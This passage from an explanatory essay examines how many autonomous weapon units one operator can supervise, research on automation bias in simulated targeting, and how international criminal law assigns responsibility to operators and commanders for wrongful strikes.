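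However, the 70% covers everything an operator does. If target reviews take 67.5%, they leave only 30 seconds in every 20 minutes for radio messages, route changes and failing batteries before the operator reaches the threshold. The figure also comes from experiments on supervising vehicles and does not mark a point at which people begin to mistake civilians for fighters.

The legal test is whether the attacker took feasible precautions, and an operator's workload does not settle that. An operator who is busy 40% of the time can still approve an attack without looking properly, while one who is busy 90% of the time as missiles approach a city may have done everything practicable. According to The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for commanders who have less than 90 seconds to decide on an AI recommendation.

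The 70% figure is still useful as a warning. A commander who plans to exceed it should be able to explain why the reviews will still be careful, for example because most of them concern ships in an empty stretch of sea.

### When the software recommends the wrong target

An operator can have enough time and still approve the wrong target because the software recommended it. This tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies is called *automation bias*. It can also lead people to do nothing because the system has not raised an alarm. Investigators saw signs of this bias in the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003.

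*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with simulated drone strikes. In the first, 135 people saw a quick series of pictures marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, which, unknown to them, was random. When it disagreed, people changed their identification 58.3% of the time and reversed the matching decision about whether to kill 61.9% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

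The participants had no way to check the robot's opinion, since the second picture contained no evidence. Those who changed their minds had been less confident to begin with. It is understandable to defer in that position to a partner that might have seen more. Real operators could be in a similar position if they switch to a unit's camera late and see a few seconds of poor video.

People with relevant expertise seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on realistic tasks from their own field. Several of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the advice carefully.

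*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier trials, which they could check for themselves, cadets switched to the AI's answer an estimated 8.3% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for members of the public of similar age and education. As a share of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, switches to a wrong answer made up 3.9% for cadets and 9% for the public.

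The cadets also rejected correct AI advice in about 44% of trials, roughly as often as the public did. They may have distrusted the software or just been confident in their first answer. Rejecting correct advice can be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

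Researchers in Israel also found distrust, using a task much closer to real targeting. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a detailed replica of a system used in combat, according to the abstract reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. Shereshevsky, one of the three researchers, reports that this difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He found no automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study. The results also concern trust, and an explanation can make people trust a recommendation without making it correct.

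Evidence from wars is harder to interpret. Early reports said Israeli operators had only seconds to approve people in Gaza suggested as targets by a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence threshold commanders had agreed to accept for identifying targets. If so, an investigator should look first at that threshold.

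The findings conflict less than they seem to, because people often followed the AI when they could not check its answer, and did so much less often when they had training and something to compare it with. So the operator's information about the situation and the time available may matter as much as their attitude to AI. None of these experiments had people approve attacks while supervising several units, so they cannot show how automation bias changes with the number of units per operator.

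The cadet study also did not test whether people fail to act when the system gives no warning, which is the more worrying mistake in veto mode. A short experiment may miss this kind of complacency. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen two hundred correct identifications may look less carefully at the next one.

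Software can also limit what the operator is able to judge. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) describes systems that discard the alternatives and present a single "best" target. The operator may study that target for 90 seconds without learning that the software had also produced another possible identification. A useful display would include the main alternative, as in "armoured vehicle, possibly a tractor", so that the operator knows what to check.

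### Adding a second operator

The obvious remedy for an overloaded operator is to add a second one. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo tested this in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (2010) with 48 people who searched for simulated bombs and mines. Sixteen worked alone and the rest worked in pairs, nine of which were married couples. In the harder version of the task, each person or pair had 14 robots.

Pairs found only slightly more mines than people working alone (30.5 on average, compared with 28), partly because the last mines were scattered and hard to find. But members of pairs answered 42% more questions from a simulated superior, and reported 36% less mental activity and 27% less time pressure. A force that counted only mines would therefore miss the value of a second operator in giving people time to think.

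Pairs also found more mines when they divided the work by task, with one of them concentrating on the mine-clearing robots. An armed team might have one soldier manage routes and batteries while another reviews targets, although nobody in this experiment had to judge whether to kill a person.

Two operators can divide the nine units in the earlier example, which gives each an average review load of about 34%. Alternatively, both can review every target, which keeps each operator's load at 67.5% but gives every attack a second opinion. That opinion is more useful if the second operator decides before seeing the first one's answer. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their minds almost as often in response to a human analyst as to an AI.

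## When the operator is criminally responsible

An operator can approve the wrong target after a careful look, a hurried one, or none at all. The victims die in each case, but a criminal court has to tell the cases apart because guilt depends on the operator's state of mind as well as the act.

Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives a useful example. People have programmed a weapon to attack military targets such as tanks, and it attacks a bus full of civilians. Suppose an operator was supervising that unit. To convict the operator of a war crime, a court would have to answer five questions:

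1. Was there an attack of a kind that the law makes criminal, with whatever result the law requires?
2. Did the operator carry it out, or fail to stop it despite a legal duty to do so?
3. Did that act or failure cause the result?
4. Did the operator have the mental element?
5. Does a defence apply, such as a mistake of fact or a superior's order?

All five concern *direct responsibility*, which is liability for one's own act, order or culpable omission. A superior can also be liable for subordinates' crimes, under separate rules.

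There is little precedent for holding an operator criminally responsible. Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, found that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. Lawyers therefore argue from two treaties. Article 85 of Additional Protocol I lists "grave breaches", which states must prosecute. The Rome Statute, which founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), lists war crimes and sets general rules on who is guilty of them. An operator would more probably face a national court or a court martial than the ICC, and that court would apply its country's version of these rules.

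### A prohibited attack and the person who carried it out

Under Article 85, attacking civilians is a grave breach only if it is wilful and causes death or serious injury. Under the Rome Statute, the crime is complete once someone intentionally directs an attack at civilians, even if the attack misses them. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, considers this difference important for prosecutors, who under the Statute do not have to prove that a particular attack killed particular people.

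Both treaties also make it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause excessive harm to civilians. The Rome Statute requires the harm to be "clearly" excessive and does not list this crime among those for civil wars.

Failing to check a target is not in itself a crime under either treaty. An operator who neglects the precautions that Article 57 of the Protocol requires breaks the law of war but does not necessarily commit a war crime.

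Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers people who commit a crime alone, jointly or "through another person", as well as those who order it or assist. Rethinking SLIC, a website on liability for international crimes, points out that software is not a person, so an operator cannot commit a crime through it in that sense. By Gaeta's simpler reasoning, the operator attacked the bus even if the software chose it, because whoever employs the weapon performs the act. That holds even if the software malfunctioned, just as an artillery crew has still made an attack when a faulty shell lands on a house. She compares the operator to the driver of a Tesla that ran a red light near Los Angeles in 2019 while its Autopilot was on, killing two people. A court convicted the driver, who was supposed to be supervising the car.

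Causation is easy to prove if the operator approved an attack and the missile hit a bus seconds later. It is harder to prove if the operator launched the unit hours earlier and the software made several choices in between. Bo expects courts to ask whether the developer or user could have foreseen the outcome, but warns that courts may be unable to determine this when the software is opaque.

### How certain the operator had to be

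Most cases would depend on the mental element. The table shows how the two treaties apply to an operator who approved the attack on the bus.

| What the operator had in mind | Protocol I, as the Yugoslavia tribunal read it | Rome Statute, as the ICC has read it |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to hit civilians | Guilty | Guilty |
| Was practically certain that it was a civilian bus | Guilty | Guilty |
| Saw a real risk that it was one, and went ahead | Guilty | Probably not guilty |
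| Never thought of the risk, though a careful operator would have | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Common-law countries call the third state of mind *recklessness*. Many continental systems have a similar concept, *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a possible harm and accepts it.

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) accepted recklessness in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. Gaeta explains that the attacker had to intend the attack, but only had to be reckless about whether the people attacked were civilians. The judgment excludes mere negligence, but its statement that the attacker "should have been aware" of their civilian status comes close to a negligence standard. A court in Bosnia and Herzegovina later followed the tribunal's approach.

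The Rome Statute is stricter. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. The person must mean to cause a consequence or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the ICC confirmed in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, that this standard excludes recklessness and dolus eventualis. Bo notes that scholars still disagree about dolus eventualis.

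*Indiscriminate attacks* are those not aimed at any specific military target. Both treaties criminalise the disproportionate kind, but neither has a general crime covering the rest. The ICTY treated them as attacks on civilians, and so did the ICC in its judgment on another Congolese commander, Bosco Ntaganda. Gaeta doubts that the Rome Statute allows this, because the ICC's own definition of the crime requires the attacker to intend civilians to be the target, which is different from firing without caring what is there.

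Even if recklessness were accepted everywhere, it would not cover an operator who failed to notice the risk. According to the Asser Institute's summary of Bo's earlier research, *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, even dolus eventualis would be missing in most cases where people and machines work together. Coco's *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* describes how automation bias and complacency can keep operators from recognising a machine's errors. An operator who has stopped paying attention belongs in the last row of the table and is not guilty under either treaty.

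### Mistakes and orders

Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact is a defence only if it negates the mental element. An operator who honestly believed that a bus was a tank did not intend to attack civilians, and the article does not require the belief to be reasonable. However, a court is less likely to accept that a very unreasonable belief was honest. Some national laws require the mistake to be reasonable, at least for certain offences.

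The defence would protect an operator deceived by an enemy. *Modes of Liability for AI Enabled Crimes* describes a hypothetical cyberattack that corrupts targeting data, causing an unsuspecting army to strike hospitals and shelters. Only the attacker intends to hit those buildings, even though the operator approves the strikes.

A mistake about the law is rarely a defense. An operator who sees a wounded fighter crawling away and believes it is lawful to kill him is mistaken only about the law.

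Superior orders are a narrow defence too. Article 33 applies only if the operator was legally obliged to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to "attack the bus, whoever is in it" would fail the last condition. An order to supervise twenty units in veto mode probably would not, because it would not seem obviously criminal to the operator. The ICTY's statute did not allow this defence and let judges consider orders only to reduce a sentence.

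### Approving one strike or a whole batch

In approval mode, the operator's approval is clearly an act, so criminal responsibility depends almost entirely on what the operator saw and thought. If the screen showed "tank, possibly a bus" and the operator approved the attack after four seconds, that is good evidence that the operator knew the target might be a bus. If the software had discarded the alternative and shown only "tank", approving just as quickly might show only carelessness.

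Criminal responsibility is harder to determine when the operator approves targets in a batch. Suppose the operator approves twenty targets with one click after examining twelve of them, and the bus is among the other eight. The operator has attacked the bus without forming any particular belief about it. Courts in some countries treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as though they knew it, but it is uncertain whether the ICC would.

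The operator may also know from test results that some of the targets will be wrong. Suppose the software is wrong in 2% of attacks, and its errors are independent of one another. The chance of at least one wrongful attack among *n* is:

P = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

The chance that at least one attack is wrong is about 87% for 100 attacks and 99% for 228. An operator who approves 228 attacks at once is therefore practically certain that at least one will be wrong, even though each is 98% likely to be right.

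There is a serious argument that this amounts to knowledge. Someone who throws a grenade into a crowded market can be guilty without knowing whom it will kill. On this view, an operator who makes a single decision knowing that it will lead to an attack on a protected person is likewise not excused by not knowing who that person will be.

But the person with the grenade is attacking the crowd, while the operator is trying to attack 228 military targets. The argument also makes guilt depend on how the army divides the work. If twelve operators approve 19 attacks each, the chance of a wrongful one falls to about 32% per operator. No operator is then practically certain of approving a wrongful attack, although the software, the care taken and the expected number of victims are the same. Any army that fights for long enough also knows that some of its shells will hit the wrong house, and if that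 knowledge were enough for guilt, every long campaign would be criminal from the start.

No international court has settled whether an operator of autonomous weapons who knows the error rate for a batch of strikes has knowledge about each strike in it, but the better view is that the operator does not. Where the law accepts recklessness as a basis for liability, knowing the rate can still be evidence of it. The error rate then matters more than the total number of errors. It also matters whether the operator could easily have reduced the rate, for instance by looking at the eight unexamined targets.

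Knowing the software's error rate can amount to knowledge about a particular strike when the errors follow a pattern. If an operator knows that the software labels every bus with a roof rack as a rocket launcher, and the picture shows a roof rack, the 2% average doesn't apply to that strike. *Modes of Liability for AI Enabled Crimes* also describes a general who knows that a weapon has mistaken civilians for combatants before, but dismisses the concern and lets the weapon operate. It then attacks a school. An operator with the same information would be aware of a risk, but to show practical certainty, a prosecutor would need evidence of earlier mistakes that closely resembled this one.

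### Failing to stop a unit in time

In veto mode, the unit attacks unless the operator intervenes. Most national legal systems can treat a failure to intervene as equivalent to an act, a doctrine known as *commission by omission*. The Asser Institute's *New publication failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* (2023) compares it to letting someone drown when one could easily have saved them. The doctrine normally requires a legal duty to act, which a lifeguard has but a passer-by may not, as well as the ability to act.

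Bo (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds the duty in Article 57 and in the national laws, manuals and rules of engagement that apply it to individual soldiers. A person in charge of a dangerous thing has a duty to prevent it from doing harm, and she argues that an autonomous weapon is such a thing. Article 86 of the Protocol supports her position, since it obliges states to repress grave breaches that result from failing to act when under a duty to do so.

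The Rome Statute contains no general rule on commission by omission. Its drafters deleted a proposed one, and scholars disagree about what the deletion implies. As Bo explains, commission by omission also seems to apply only to crimes that require a result, such as a death. The ICC's crime of attacking civilians requires no result, which makes it easier to prosecute an operator who approved an attack but may make it harder to prosecute one who merely let it happen. Knut Dörmann, whose study of the Statute's war crimes Bo cites, takes an even narrower view. He considers failing to suspend an attack a war crime only if the failure reveals an intention to attack civilians. Letting the same obvious mistake through ten times might reveal such an intention.

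A court should not convict an operator who had the duty but no time to perform it. Bo makes the ability to act a condition of liability, as do most national systems and the ICTY's case law. She quotes the lawyers Marco Sassòli and Anne Quintin, who give formal authority less weight than "the practical possibility to take precautions".

An operator may have time to stop an attack but not to recognise that its target is protected. Suppose an alert gives 30 seconds to stop the attack on the bus, and the operator spends the first 26 reviewing another unit's target. The remaining four seconds are enough to press a button but may be too few to recognise a bus. The duty to suspend an attack arises when it becomes *apparent* that the target is protected, and that may not have happened in four seconds. If the operator had been ordered to stop every attack they had not reviewed, four seconds would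 have been enough to obey. Ignoring that order would be a disciplinary offence, and perhaps a crime if the operator had also recognised the danger.

The prosecution would then have to prove that the operator could still have stopped the attack. If a stop command took five seconds to reach the unit, sending it four seconds before the strike would not have prevented the deaths.

A court could also look at an earlier choice that the operator had time to make, such as muting the alerts or accepting eight more units after realising that the first eight were already too many. But the mental element must be present at the moment the prosecution relies on, and muting an alert because it is annoying is very different from intending to attack civilians.

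Trying to avoid the law on omissions by treating the launch as the criminal act has the same problem. Gaeta's reasoning allows this, since the operator employed the weapon, but at launch the operator knew nothing about the bus. Once the bus appeared on the screen, the operator may have known enough, but the Rome Statute does not clearly make the operator's conduct from then on a crime.

### Supervising attacks already delegated

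In delegated mode, launching the unit is still an act by the operator. The launch can be a war crime if the operator knew enough at the time, for example that the unit attacks large vehicles and that the only large vehicles on the road it was sent to were evacuation buses. Without that kind of knowledge, a conviction for the launch is unlikely.

If the unit still has a link and a stop control, the operator's position resembles that in veto mode. If the operator happens to see the bus on a camera feed, understands what it is and has time to stop the attack, they have the same duty to do so. Article 57 still applies in delegated mode. Without a link or a stop control, the operator could not have stopped the attack, so there is no criminal omission. Bo's *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023) argues for a new treaty obligation to keep weapons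 under human control, because otherwise nobody would be accountable for some unlawful attacks.

This creates an awkward incentive for operators to look away, because an operator who watches the feeds closely may acquire the knowledge that makes an omission criminal.

### Heller and Bo on the accountability gap

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, denies that these problems are specific to autonomous weapons. Heller's *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) argues that combat distorts human judgement so badly that machines will eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. On accountability, Bo quotes and summarises Heller's argument that ordinary war already produces deaths for which nobody is criminally responsible, such as when a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions or a soldier attacks a vehicle in the honest belief that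 it is an enemy tank. On this view, autonomous weapons create a new problem only if they widen this gap in responsibility, and Heller expects better target recognition to narrow it.

Whether the gap grows depends on how one measures it. Suppose that crews without autonomous weapons make five wrongful attacks in every hundred, and one of the five is a crime. Nobody is criminally responsible for the other four. Suppose also that autonomous units make only two wrongful attacks in every hundred, neither of them a crime. The number of wrongful attacks for which nobody is criminally responsible has halved, as Heller would predict, but their share of all wrongful attacks has risen from 80% to 100%. If each operator then supervises more units and the force makes 300 attacks instead of a hundred, there are six such attacks, more than the original four. Heller's conclusion therefore depends on the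 number of attacks as well as the accuracy of each.

Bo's reply accepts that the gap already exists, but not that it is inevitable. She thinks armies use the word "mistake" too readily for failures of a whole system, in which everybody involved can believe that somebody else was at fault. She also rejects the comparison between human and machine errors, because many states are choosing to combine humans and machines, and an error by one often causes an error by the other. She expects prosecutors to rely more on omissions and on the risks people knowingly took. But she fears courts may blame the nearest person, as investigators of some aircraft accidents blamed pilots for failures of automated systems.

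In the rejoinder *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) concedes that automation bias is a reasonable worry, but only when the machine's advice is wrong. When the advice is right, Heller argues, the greater danger is that a human will ignore it. The rejoinder focuses on compliance with the law and does not return to criminal liability.

Heller is persuasive about an operator who examines a target carefully and makes an honest mistake, since the same mistake by a tank crew would not be a crime. Bo has the stronger case on veto mode. When an attack goes ahead because the army gave one person more alerts than anyone could answer, a malfunctioning missile is a poor comparison, because a careful army could have prevented the attack.

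### Lesser military offences

When a war crime cannot be proved, military law often provides a lesser charge. Under Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, a soldier commits *dereliction of duty* by neglecting a duty that the soldier knew or reasonably should have known about. The prosecution does not have to prove any intention towards civilians. If the neglect causes a death, the maximum sentence includes 18 months' confinement, or two years if the dereliction was wilful. Britain's Armed Forces Act 2006 similarly makes it an offence to perform a duty negligently. An operator may also have disobeyed an order, such as a rule of engagement requiring a second look at every vehicle. Some national laws would also allow a charge of manslaughter or negligent homicide.

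A case from Afghanistan shows how charges for a mistaken attack can be reduced. In April 2002 an American F-16 pilot, Major Harry Schmidt, mistook gunfire from Canadian soldiers on a night exercise near Kandahar for an attack and bombed them, killing four. The air force first charged him with involuntary manslaughter, but in 2004 it dealt with the case outside a court martial, found him guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him about $5,700.

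An operator of several units could be charged with dereliction for muting alerts, skipping reviews or failing to report an unmanageable load. Operators would also have less to gain by looking away, because failing to watch the feeds can itself be the offence. The American rules, however, exclude failures caused by ineptitude, and give the example of a recruit who tries hard in rifle training and still fails to qualify. An operator who tries hard to answer twenty units' alerts and misses one has a similar defence. The prosecution must also identify the duty, which is difficult if two operators shared the screen and nobody had told either which units to watch.

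## When the commander is responsible

If a commander assigns twenty units to an operator who can properly supervise only four, and one unit destroys a bus full of civilians without the operator noticing, the operator has probably committed no war crime. The commander may be responsible instead, because they could foresee the problem and had the authority to prevent it.

Under *command responsibility*, a superior is criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, even if the superior neither ordered them nor took part. Courts developed this doctrine for commanders whose soldiers murdered, raped and looted. It is much harder to apply to a commander whose subordinate was simply overwhelmed.

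### From Yamashita to the Rome Statute

The modern doctrine of command responsibility began with General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. His troops killed huge numbers of civilians, particularly in Manila. In 1945 an American military commission sentenced him to death for failing to control them, although the prosecution had little direct evidence that he had ordered the killings or known about them. The US Supreme Court refused to intervene. Justice Frank Murphy objected in dissent that American forces had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's communications, then blamed him for losing control. A commander of unmanned units might make the same objection if an enemy jammed the links to them.

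Additional Protocol I defined the doctrine more narrowly in 1977. Under Article 87, commanders must make sure their forces know the rules, prevent breaches, and report or punish those that occur. Article 86 makes superiors responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew about it, or should have realized it from information they had, and did not take all feasible measures within their power.

The Yugoslavia tribunal examined these requirements in the Čelebići case, about a prison camp in Bosnia where guards killed and tortured Serb detainees. In 1998 it convicted the camp's commander, Zdravko Mucić, but acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had coordinated forces in the area, because he lacked *effective control* over the guards. Effective control is the actual ability to prevent or punish crimes, so a formal title is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish it.

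On appeal in 2001, the judges ruled that superiors had no general duty to look for crimes. A superior had "reason to know" only if the available information gave notice of possible crimes. That information could be general, such as a report that some soldiers were violent or had been drinking before a mission.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute expects more of military commanders. It covers those who knew about the crimes and those who, as the text quoted in *Prosecutor v. Bemba* puts it, "should have known". Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, describe this as a negligence standard, which is unusually low for war crimes. To convict a military commander, the prosecution has to prove that:

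1. The commander had effective control over the people who committed the crime.
2. The commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to do so.
3. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it to the authorities.

Article 28 also requires the crime to result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

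### The Bemba appeal

The ICC examined the third element in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia fought in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. In 2016 the trial judges convicted him of murder, rape and pillaging by his troops and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. The appeal judges acquitted him two years later, by three votes to two.

According to the ICC's 2018 appeal judgment, commanders do not have to take every conceivable measure. They may weigh benefits against drawbacks and choose the measure that least disrupts their operations, provided they can reasonably expect it to prevent or repress the crimes. A court must not judge them with hindsight and must identify the specific steps a reasonably diligent commander would have taken.

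The trial judges had suggested that Bemba could have moved his troops away from civilians. The ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018) explains that the majority refused to count this against him because the prosecution had never listed it among the measures he should have taken, so he could not prepare a defence. Reducing the number of units one soldier supervises is a similar kind of measure. A prosecutor would need to allege from the start that the commander should have assigned the soldier four units instead of twenty, or added a second operator, and then prove that this was possible on the day.

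The acquittal remains controversial. A contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* complains that the majority demanded too little of commanders, given that the statute requires "all" necessary measures. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* warns that commanders could use their distance from the fighting to escape their duties. Another commenter on the ICC Forum accepts that the decision departs from earlier case law but considers it fairer to commanders.

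The two dissenting judges pointed out that Bemba could not name any investigation he had attempted and found impossible. Similarly, it would be reasonable to ask a commander who blames a shortage of operators whether they ever requested another one.

### The missing crime

Command responsibility requires a crime by someone other than the commander. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) argues that a human subordinate must have committed a crime, or been about to commit one, with all its elements. A machine cannot form the intention that a war crime requires. If the operator also lacked that intention, there is no crime for which the commander can be held responsible.

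This has a perverse result when the commander sets the ratio of units to operators. The more the commander overloads the operator, the weaker the case against both of them. An operator supervising four units has time to look. If they recognise the bus and approve the attack anyway, they commit a war crime, and a commander who had good reason to expect this and did nothing is also liable. An operator supervising twenty units is less likely to recognise the bus and therefore less likely to be guilty, which also makes the commander harder to convict.

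### Treating the machine as a subordinate

Some lawyers would count the weapon itself as the commander's subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (2020) that a commander's relationship with an autonomous cyber weapon "resembles and replicates the relationship between commanders and their soldiers". Soldiers and weapons both work within a system that lets the commander plan, supervise and correct what they do, even when they make some choices alone.

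Spadaro replies that commanders also decide where to send ordinary weapons and when to withdraw them, yet a missile is not considered a subordinate. A second objection is that a commander must be able to punish subordinates or refer them for prosecution, which is impossible with a machine. This objection is less convincing, since a commander can switch off or reprogram a faulty unit, and preventing another attack may matter more than punishment.

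The lack of an underlying crime is a more serious difficulty. Spadaro reports that Buchan and Tsagourias think a commander can be liable if the weapon carries out the prohibited act, such as an attack on civilians. They draw on the idea that a superior may still be liable when a court excuses the soldier who committed the crime, for example because of mental illness. But such excuses are exceptional, while no machine can ever have the mental element of a crime. The comparison also doesn't cover a human operator who honestly mistakes a bus for a tank, because the operator has committed no crime for a court to excuse.

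Scharf and Bazzy want judges to recognise "digital subordinates", mainly so that the "should have known" standard can apply to people who rely on targeting software. They would treat operators, developers and procurement officers as commanders too. They accept that the software has no intentions, and would put the duty of discipline on the people behind it.

One of the proposal's examples suggests that the new category is often unnecessary. In 2023 Israel used an experimental audio tool to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander in Gaza. Officers approved a strike despite warnings within the military that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and more than 125 civilians died. A court could ask whether the people who approved the attack knew it would cause excessive harm, without treating the audio tool as a subordinate.

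Where the category would change the outcome of a case, it would make a negligent person liable for a war crime that no human committed. That is a large step for judges to take alone. Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids them to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and defence lawyers would argue that the same restraint should apply to forms of liability.

### Testing Miller's proposal

Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer, uses the analogy more cautiously. In *Command Responsibility* (2021), he tries to define *meaningful human control*, the proposed standard that humans must control attacks well enough to answer for them. His definition is "the control necessary to facilitate responsible command". Under this definition, commanders must be able to understand the weapon and explain its limits to their forces, restrict at least where and when it operates, and investigate if it does something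 unexpected.

Miller's example is a weapon that targets tanks but mistakes other vehicles for them slightly more often than a human would. A commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, use it when there is little traffic and set up roadblocks to keep civilians away. Closer to towns, the commander might have to mark areas where it must not fire, or have a human supervise it.

This works well as a guide to what commanders should do, but it needs a further requirement when one operator supervises several units. A supervisor with nineteen other weapons to watch could provide little real supervision near the town. The commander must therefore also know how many attacks the supervisor can judge, and be able to limit the number of units accordingly.

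Miller's argument is less successful as an account of criminal guilt. He argues that a commander who failed to take the necessary measures could be liable under Article 86, which concerns breaches by subordinates. But he does not explain whose breach this would be when the weapon made the mistake and the operator was innocent.

He also argues that a commander cannot be liable for an unforeseeable failure the first time it happens, but may be liable for ignoring it and continuing to use the weapon. This is reasonable for a hidden software fault. A commander who assigns an operator too many units can less easily call the failure unforeseeable, because a calculation before the mission can show that the operator will not keep up.

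### The commander as the attacker

A prosecutor may be able to get around the problem of the missing crime by charging the commander with committing one directly. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that commanders are perpetrators if they launch an autonomous weapon intending it to kill civilians, or knowing that it will do so in the ordinary course of events. They doubt that this will cover weapons that choose targets in complicated surroundings, where the commander may not have expected a crime.

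A commander can be guilty even if the operator is innocent, because Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers crimes committed "through another person", whether or not that person is guilty. Suppose the commander knows that a column of vehicles is carrying evacuees, but tells the operator that the vehicles are troop carriers and orders an attack. The operator makes an honest mistake, but the commander has used the operator to attack civilians. A commander who deliberately overloaded an operator so that nobody would notice the evacuees could be guilty in the same way.

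Such a plan would be hard to prove from the ratio of units to soldiers alone. Most commanders who assign too many units to one soldier want to hit more military targets and hope for few mistakes. A commander who orders attacks knowing that nobody will check for civilians might be directly guilty in courts where recklessness is enough to convict, but probably not at the ICC.

### Whether the operator is also a commander

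The operator is still the commander's subordinate, even though directing twenty machines can look more like leading a platoon than firing a rifle. The commander gives the orders and can replace or discipline the operator, and must therefore make sure that the operator is properly trained, including in how the system can fail and how to shut it down. If the operator commits a crime, the commander may be liable for failing to prevent it, or for failing to punish or report it.

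The operator is also using weapons and can be directly responsible for attacks with them. This is true however many units the operator supervises, although the operator's influence over each attack may become very small. Spadaro cites research suggesting that operators cannot control a swarm as such and can only change how its members respond to one another or to their surroundings.

Treating the operator as the machines' commander would have harsher consequences. An operator who never noticed a risk is not guilty under the usual rules, but could be guilty as a commander because they "should have known" about it. A junior soldier would then be held to a negligence standard for twenty units that someone else had assigned. Effective control would also be hardest to prove when one operator supervises the most units, because the operator then has the least practical ability to prevent an attack.

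An operator is a commander only of people. Suppose a sergeant supervises eight unmanned units with the help of two soldiers who check targets. The sergeant uses the units as weapons but commands the soldiers, so if a soldier knowingly approves an attack on civilians, the sergeant may be liable for failing to prevent it.

Renaming the operator "swarm commander" does not change the responsibility of the officer who assigned the units. The officer can delegate work to another responsible person but must still supervise that person.

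### Assigning a ratio known to be too high

A case about the ratio of units to operators depends largely on how much the commander knew about the likely result. Using the earlier figures for review load, careful reviews for twenty units would take 150% of the operator's time, so at least a third of the targets could not get a careful review.

A commander who has seen this calculation knows to expect mistakes, but not necessarily crimes. The report of drunken soldiers in the Čelebići appeal was a warning that people might commit crimes, whereas a report of an overloaded operator is mainly a warning of honest errors. The commander has a much clearer warning of reckless attacks if the logs show that the operator repeatedly took four seconds or less to approve targets marked "possible bus".

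A commander knows more about the risks after a wrongful death. Spadaro thinks that the first malfunction may not amount to a crime, but that it puts the superior and the operator on notice. The superior may then have to withdraw the system until the fault is corrected. Likewise, if an investigation finds that supervising twenty units left the operator no time to stop the attack on the bus, a commander who assigns twenty again the next morning can no longer call the danger theoretical. Command responsibility still requires a crime by the operator or another subordinate.

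A commander can often reduce the danger without giving up most of the units, for example by adding an operator, switching from veto to approval mode, or keeping the units out of busy areas. By the reasoning of the Bemba majority, a commander could choose approval mode over assigning fewer units to each operator if approval mode would reasonably protect civilians and cause less disruption. If missiles are approaching a city and only one operator is available, the commander may have no better option than to have that operator supervise many units.

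Sometimes a headquarters sets the number of units per operator and the local commander cannot change it. The local commander can still object, restrict the mission or report that the operator cannot keep up. Miller stresses that command responsibility applies at every level. An investigator should therefore find out who had the power to provide another operator, as well as who assigned the units that day.

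The possible offences depend on what the prosecution can prove. The table covers cases where a unit killed civilians and the commander had practical ways to prevent it.

| What the commander knew | Most likely basis for liability |
|---|---|
| The operator was deliberately attacking civilians | Command responsibility for the operator's war crimes |
| The target was civilian, though the operator believed it was military | Direct responsibility for a war crime |
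| Nobody would check for civilians in a crowded area, and the commander accepted the risk | Possibly direct responsibility where recklessness is enough, but probably not at the ICC |
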